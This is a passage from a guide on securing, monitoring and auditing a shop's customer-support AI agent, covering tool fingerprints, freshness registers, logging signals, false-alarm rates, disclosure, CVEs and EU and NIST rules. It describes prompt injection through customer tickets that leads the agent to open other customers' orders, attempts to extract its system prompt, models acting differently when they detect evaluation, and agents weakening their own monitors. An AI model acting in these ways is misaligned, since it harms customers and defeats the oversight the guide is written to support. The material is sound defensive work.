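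The testers can upload a harmless sheet with a false date, a false author and a wrong return period, and ask the agent how long customers have to return an item. The agent should give the correct period. If it doesn't, the developers should take the date from the storage system and the source from the account that uploaded the file. Respan notes that a downloaded model's documentation likewise describes where the model came from but does not guarantee it.

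Tool descriptions can also change after a review. The model reads them to decide when and how to use each tool, so a new sentence in a description can change what the agent does. The risk is greater when another company runs the tool and supplies the description each time the agent connects. When the shop approves a tool, it can save a fingerprint of the description and parameter list, which is a value that changes if the text is edited. Whenever the application starts, it computes each tool's fingerprint again and refuses to load the tool if the fingerprint doesn't match the saved one.

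A matching fingerprint proves only that the text is the same. The company could still have changed what the tool does, so the shop also needs to call the tool directly a few times and compare the results with those from the review.

### Scores with an expiry date

A severity score can depend on facts that change. Suppose the team had set Finding A's exploit maturity in CVSS to Unreported before the repair, which gave a score of 6.3. If someone had published a working attack on the agent the next day, the score should have risen to 7.4, and a real attack should have raised it to 8.7. Anyone who read the original score a month later would have thought the finding was still Medium when it had become High.

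Published records have the same weakness. The vector for DeepSeek-Reasonix's 5.3 score includes an exploit maturity value, set to Proof-of-Concept in November 2026. CISA's answers for the prompt leak in OpsTree's REMS date from 12 November. If attackers start to use the flaw and CISA lists it as exploited, the federal deadline for a publicly exposed system falls from 60 days to 14. A company that had copied CISA's earlier answers into a spreadsheet would still see the 60-day deadline.

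Mitigations also need dates, because tests use the attack methods of their time. In AIVSS, an injection filter that had passed tests against adaptive attackers could have lowered Finding A to 6.2. If the shop decided that a test more than six months old supports only partial mitigation, the score would go back up to 7.7 until someone repeated the test.

Each score should therefore include the date it was assigned, the version of the method, the date of the latest information about attacks, the date any control it relies on was last tested, and a review date. Evidence of an attack triggers an immediate review, even if the review date has not arrived.

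### A freshness register for the support agent

The shop keeps these dates in a register. This is how it looks on 5 December 2026, with the help-page search in use.

| Item | What the owner compares it with | Last check | Maximum age | Owner | Action when overdue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current attack set | New tool releases and published attacks | 20 November | 30 days | Tester | Hold the next release |
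| Detectors | Replies and logs with known successes | 1 December | 30 days | Tester | Stop counting "no success" as a pass |
| Perspective API | The service's closing notice | 1 December | Ends 31 December | Developer | Have staff read a sample of replies |
| OWASP numbers | OWASP's own list | 1 October | 90 days | Security lead | Send out no new reports |
| CWE-1427 | The entry's change history | 2 November | 90 days | Security lead | Mark the label as unchecked |
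| Help-page index and cache | The deletion, correction and restriction tests | 30 November | 7 days | Support manager | Switch off help-page search |
| Tool descriptions | Fingerprints of the approved text | 5 December | 1 day | Developer | Disconnect the tool |
| Finding B's score | Ticket logs, published attacks and the prompt's contents | 20 August | 90 days | Manager who accepted the risk | Reopen the finding |
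| EPSS scores for the web server and database | FIRST's current scores | 5 December | 1 day | System administrator | Treat the likelihood as unknown |

The review of Finding B's score was due on 18 November and is 17 days late. The manager's acceptance of the risk lapses until someone checks that the prompt still contains no secrets, searches the tickets for attempts to extract the prompt, and looks for newly published attacks. If none of this changes the assessment, the score stays at 5.3 and gets a new date and the reviewer's name.

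Only two of the limits come directly from a source. Perspective API has a fixed closing date, and FIRST recalculates EPSS scores every day. The 90-day limit for Finding B has partial support, because OWASP gives both quarterly and annual reviews as examples for AIVSS. Garak's recent releases suggest checking the attack set more than twice a year, but no source shows that attacks expire after 30 days. The shop chose that limit and the remaining ones by judgement, and the register should record this so that later readers don't mistake them for an industry standard.

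A team can base these choices on the harm that out-of-date content could cause. If changes happen at random times, a team that checks every T days will notice a change after T/2 days on average and T days at worst. With a 30-day limit, the shop will learn of a new attack about 15 days after publication on average. That is probably acceptable now that the order tools check ownership. A wrong return period could mislead hundreds of customers in 15 days, so the index has a seven-day limit.

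### Recent dates on unreviewed items

The register is only useful if "last check" means that a person or a test compared the item with its source, but many dates record something else. The page for CWE-1427 in version 4.19.1 is dated 21 January 2026, but according to its history, the entry last changed on 11 December 2025. The January release was an unscheduled correction to a different part of the catalogue, so a team that relied on its date would have thought the entry had just been reviewed. The page also cited OWASP's description of prompt injection with a date of October 2023, two editions behind the current list.

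The shop's own files can also have new dates but old content. If a nightly job rebuilds the help-page index, every page may carry today's date, including one that nobody has read since 2024. A tester who corrects a spelling mistake in the attack file gives it a new modification date without adding an attack.

The shop therefore records the last change and the last review separately. For each review, the owner names the source and version they consulted and notes what they found, such as which new attacks they considered and why they left any out. Once a quarter, someone other than the owner picks a few rows with recent dates and asks to see this evidence. If there is none, the row goes back to its previous date, and the team takes the action the register lists for an overdue item.

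## Watching the live system and keeping evidence for others

Between reviews, the shop learns of an attack only if someone is watching the live agent or an outsider reports it. Monitoring and outside reports also produce records that an auditor, regulator or business customer may later want to see.

### What monitoring adds to testing

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, explains why testing before release is not enough. Most such tests run in controlled settings, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in real use.

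The shop's customers attach photographs, paste in whole email threads and write in languages the testers don't speak. Some will try things no tester thought of. The live tools may also have permissions that the test copy lacks, for instance if a developer widened the account's access to fix an urgent fault and never updated the copy.

But monitoring detects an attack only after someone has tried it. A log with no alerts doesn't show how the agent would handle an attack nobody has tried, so the shop still needs its tests.

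Ordinary security monitoring would miss much of this. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a May 2026 NIST workshop discussed how network, endpoint and identity monitoring can fail to capture prompt injection. When someone hijacks the shop's agent, it still connects to the order database from the usual server with the usual account, so detecting the attack requires a record of what the agent requested and for whom.

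### Signals worth recording

According to OWASP, a log of tool use should record which agent called which tool, when, with what parameters and for what purpose. The shop adds the ticket number, the customer who filed the ticket, the owner of each order and the model identifier.

| Signal | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A tool opens an order that belongs to someone other than the ticket's author | The ownership check has failed | Almost none |
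| A tool refuses a request | Someone is trying to reach other customers' orders | A mistyped order number |
| Unusually large replies, or data going to a new address | Data is leaving the system | A long order history, or a new courier |
| Many similar tickets from one account | An attacker is refining the wording | A frustrated customer |
| A new model identifier or tool description | The baseline has changed | A planned release |

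The first signal is the most valuable. It only compares two customer numbers, so nearly every alarm is a real incident. Refusals matter more now that the shop has repaired Finding A, because a blocked attack may leave no other trace. A team that logged only successful calls would conclude that nobody had tried an attack.

The agent should not be able to edit these records. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga notes that agents have weakened their own monitors, and advises treating an agent's report of its actions as a claim, not as evidence. The shop therefore relies on the order database's log, which the agent's account cannot change. Every log includes the ticket number so that staff don't have to match entries from the ticket system, the model provider and the database by time.

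### The privacy cost of logs

A full log duplicates customers' names, addresses and complaints, and often more people can read the log than the original. Removing names may not be enough, because timestamps and details of an agent's activity could still identify the user, according to research on AI agents that Rao and colleagues cite.

Deleting logs quickly protects customers but can destroy evidence. The TechRadar article gives two examples from AI companies. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the police went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach. If the logs had been deleted after 30 days, they would have been gone by then in both cases.

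The shop keeps records of tool calls for a year, including customer and order numbers but no message text. It keeps tickets for 90 days in the exact form the agent received, since a version that shows only visible text would omit hidden instructions. When staff open an incident, they save the relevant tickets for longer. The shop chose these periods itself and should check them against privacy law.

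### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose one request in 100,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. In 100,000 requests it catches 0.9 attacks on average and raises about 1,000 false alarms, or about 1,100 for each attack it catches. The share of alarms that are real is

sq / (sq + f(1 − q))

where q is the share of requests that are attacks, s is the share of attacks the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless requests it flags. Here the result is about 0.09%.

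With 2,000 tickets a day, the shop would get 20 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, staff would spend about 93 hours for every attack they found, and they would probably stop reading carefully long before that.

Catching every attack would barely help, since there would still be 1,000 false alarms per attack. Reducing wrong flags from 1% to 0.01% would leave 11. The shop could also require two detectors to agree. If their errors were independent and each had the rates above, the pair would catch 81% of attacks, with about 12 false alarms for each. In practice, both may react to the same odd phrases, which would reduce the improvement.

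The result also depends on how common attacks are. During a campaign in which one request in 1,000 is hostile, the original detector would raise only 11 false alarms per attack caught.

The shop could handle alarms without interrupting anyone. It could have the agent answer flagged tickets without its order tools, and pass those that need an order lookup to an employee. A 1% error rate would then delay at most 20 customers a day, which may be acceptable.

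Measuring how many attacks the detector misses is harder. With the original figures, it misses one attack per million requests, so a random sample of 1,000 unflagged tickets has only about a 0.1% chance of containing one. The team instead submits harmless test attacks from invented accounts and checks that each alarm reaches a person. If the detector catches 27 out of 30, the 95% interval for its detection rate is 74% to 97%. This estimate applies only to attacks like those the team planted.

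Buyers of monitoring products should ask for both false-positive and false-negative rates. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) is a plan for independent tests that would measure these rates, along with logging and support for investigations. The tests would include repeated questioning meant to reconstruct a system prompt, but would not cover standalone firewalls for agents.

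### Reports from outside

A disclosure programme gives outsiders an address for reporting flaws and rules for looking for them, and a bug bounty also pays them for the flaws they report. In its rules, the shop should tell researchers to use only their own accounts, explain whether a leaked prompt is in scope, and promise not to sue anyone who follows the rules. When a report arrives, the team replays the attack many times on its test copy.

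The first report of a real attack may come from a customer rather than a researcher. A customer who receives a stranger's address will probably complain to the support desk, so support staff need to know which complaints to pass on.

A researcher's report can also start a legal deadline. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about disclosure programmes, warns that most programme owners have no documented link between researchers' reports and the incidents they must report by law. The warning concerns US rules for critical infrastructure, but the shop could have the same problem. If it has customers in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation generally gives it 72 hours to notify the data protection authority after it learns of a personal data breach. A researcher's email that contains a real customer's order may start that period.

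### When a flaw gets a CVE number

More than 530 organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), can assign CVE numbers within their own areas, according to GovExec (2026). They include software vendors, research groups and national agencies. MITRE runs a "CNA of Last Resort" for flaws in its part of the programme that no other CNA covers.

A flaw in a hosted AI service can also get a CVE number, and CVE records have a tag for flaws found only in such services. In June 2025, Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a hostile email make the assistant leak internal data. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. But the supplier often decides whether to assign a number, so a hosted service with no CVE numbers may still have had serious flaws.

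Even Finding A could lead to a number if it came from a fault in an agent framework that other companies install. The shop should then report the fault to the framework's supplier, who could request the number.

AI companies may soon assign many CVE numbers themselves. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets terms for companies whose models find flaws faster than the usual process can handle. The flaws need not involve AI. For each flaw, the company has to provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate it, give the type of weakness and identify the product by a repository or download. That last requirement suits installed software better than hosted services.

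The company must also check whether someone else is responsible for the product. It must not assign a number if the supplier is itself a CNA. If the supplier is not a CNA, the company may assign a number and publish the record after 72 hours, provided no other CNA has done so. It should not assign a number if the attack works only in an installation that is unsupported or has little real-world relevance. The CVE Program also recommends adding SSVC answers and will review the pilot after six months.

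The 72-hour rule could cause trouble for a small supplier that needs a month to write a patch, because a public record may help attackers in the meantime. The terms also require companies to notify suppliers first and avoid exposing unpatched flaws where they can. The 72 hours is a minimum wait before publication, so a careful company can wait longer.

### Learning from an incident

Suppose the shop adds a tool that fetches delivery notes, and someone skips the direct-call test before release. A customer hides instructions in a ticket, the agent follows them and opens another customer's delivery note, and the ownership alarm goes off.

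Staff first revoke the tool's credentials. Participants at the NIST workshop pointed out that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can reach other services. Before anyone changes the system, staff then save the original ticket, the logs, the reply, and the model and prompt versions, because they may not be able to reproduce the attack later.

The incident then goes back into the assessment:

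1. **Rescore.** The team records a new finding, with exploit maturity set to Attacked and a repair deadline of 3 days.
2. **Add tests.** The ticket, several variants and a direct call for another customer's delivery note go into the regression suite.
3. **Review similar findings.** The team checks every other tool that handles customer data. One shared ownership check would be safer than a separate one in each tool.
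4. **Find out why the tests missed it.** Here the release gate failed, so adding more attacks to the suite would not be enough.

The logs can also improve on the guess that a serious attempt occurs in 20% of years. If they show eight hostile tickets in a year, a similar flaw with a 6% success rate would have about a 39% chance of at least one success. The true chance could be higher, since the shop counts only the attempts it notices.

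### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its monitoring duties cover only high-risk systems. Article 72 requires providers of these systems to monitor them throughout their lifetime under a written plan. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* summarises the draft guidance, under which serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and violations of fundamental rights.

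In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed the dates from which the main rules for high-risk systems apply. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The shop's agent is probably not high-risk, because answering questions about orders is not among the listed uses.

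The new dates cover Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, but Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, therefore treats the monitoring and reporting duties as applicable since 2 August 2026 for some Annex I products. That reading is reasonable, but the EU also postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, so a provider could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. Anyone whose product may fall under Annex I should get legal advice before relying on the later dates.

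A record of changes can show whether the Act applies to a system. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for monitoring plans. It has already drafted a form for reporting incidents, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025). The form has separate fields for when the incident happened, when someone detected it and when the manufacturer realised it was reportable, so a team that records only when it opened the case could not fill them in.

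Most providers report to a national authority. If one company develops both the model and a high-risk system built on it, the report usually goes to the EU's AI Office instead. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties under Article 55. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission published another form for them in November 2025.

### What NIST advises

NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, and much of it is unfinished. Rao and colleagues describe problems and open questions instead of giving instructions. They divide monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. They don't recommend how often to monitor, but they record workshop participants' questions about it, including "Does continuous really mean continuous?"

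NIST is developing more specific advice. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) will adapt the agency's catalogue of security controls to uses such as LLM assistants and single agents. The name changed in October, after an executive order told US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The overlays are unfinished, so a vendor cannot yet claim to meet them. NIST also plans to update its guides to incident response and log management, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

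In October, NIST and two other agencies published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies' definition of a control incident excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because the agent was following an attacker's instructions. An attack like Finding A is therefore an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Some of the advice is still useful to the shop, such as confirming that staff have contained the problem before the agent resumes work.

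### What AIUC-1 certifies

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). No law requires it, but a business customer can require certification in a contract. AIUC-1's *Security*, a summary of its security requirements, lists quarterly third-party attack tests and quarterly updates to the rules that detect hostile input. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* also lists third-party tests of tool calls at least quarterly. Schellman, which audits companies against the standard, also looks at how they monitor agents in production.

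If the shop released a new version of the agent every two weeks, outside testers who came every three months would see about one version in six, so the shop's own tests would have to cover the rest.

OWASP published an official mapping between AIVSS and AIUC-1 alongside AIVSS version 0.8. It can help a team find the controls that address a high-scoring risk, but a certificate doesn't lower the score by itself. For Finding A, the relevant AIUC-1 requirement is to limit an agent's access to data according to the user's role. Passing an audit of that requirement would support a lower mitigation factor only if the auditors had tested the shop's own order tools. AIUC reviews its standard every quarter, so a team should check which version the mapping uses.

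Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports the criticism that the certifier and the insurer are the same entity. An insurer has a reason to want strict tests because it pays for losses, but it also gains customers by certifying more companies. Mindgard sells security testing for AI, so it has a commercial interest too. A buyer can avoid relying on either company by asking for the test results behind the certificate.

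| Text | Kind | Status on 5 December 2026 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Law | Main high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Monitoring for the system's lifetime, and incident reports generally within 15 days |
| NIST report on monitoring | Voluntary | Published in March 2026 | None |
| NIST control overlays | Voluntary | In development | None yet |
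| AIUC-1 | Private certification | In use | Outside tests every three months |

### A file that an auditor could check

Auditors need more than a summary of passed tests. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* recommends independent audits at least every 12 months, and further assessments after significant changes. Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes confirmatory assessments, in which outsiders repeat a developer's tests or review its methods. Both are possible only if the company has kept the original material. The shop's file contains:

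- **Baselines:** one for every live version, with the dates it was in use.
- **Tests:** the attacks, detectors, raw replies and tool logs, including failed and interrupted runs.
- **Scores:** both scorers' answers and reasons, with dates and method versions.
- **Decisions:** repair deadlines, accepted risks and exceptions to the release gate, each with a signature.
- **Monitoring:** alarms, what staff did about them, and the results of planted attacks.
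- **Incidents:** when each one happened, when the shop learned of it and whom it told.

An auditor could pick a closed finding at random, follow it from the first ticket to the test of the fix, and rerun that test. The organization numbers its test runs in order, which makes bad results harder to leave out because a missing run leaves a gap. Auditors examine the evidence file on the organization's premises because the attack texts and customer data in it could do harm if they leaked.

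### When a certificate outlives its baseline

The auditor should also choose a recent day and ask which tests cover the version that was live that day. If the shop earned a certificate in September and changed its model in October, the certificate might not have expired by December, even though nobody outside the shop had tested the new model. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* tells auditors to check that a provider's audit policies cover automated model updates, and a company that rents its model has the same reason to check its own policies.

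A dashboard can mislead in the same way. Suppose a nightly scan runs against the test copy, which nobody has updated since September. Every morning the dashboard shows a green light and that day's date, but the result is for the old model.

The shop can prevent this by computing one fingerprint from the prompt, tools, permissions and settings of the version it tested, and another from the live version. If they differ, the dashboard shows "untested" instead of "passed". The shop can't fingerprint the weights of a model it rents, so it still depends on the logged model identifiers and the weekly regression suite to detect changes by the provider, and both could miss a small one.
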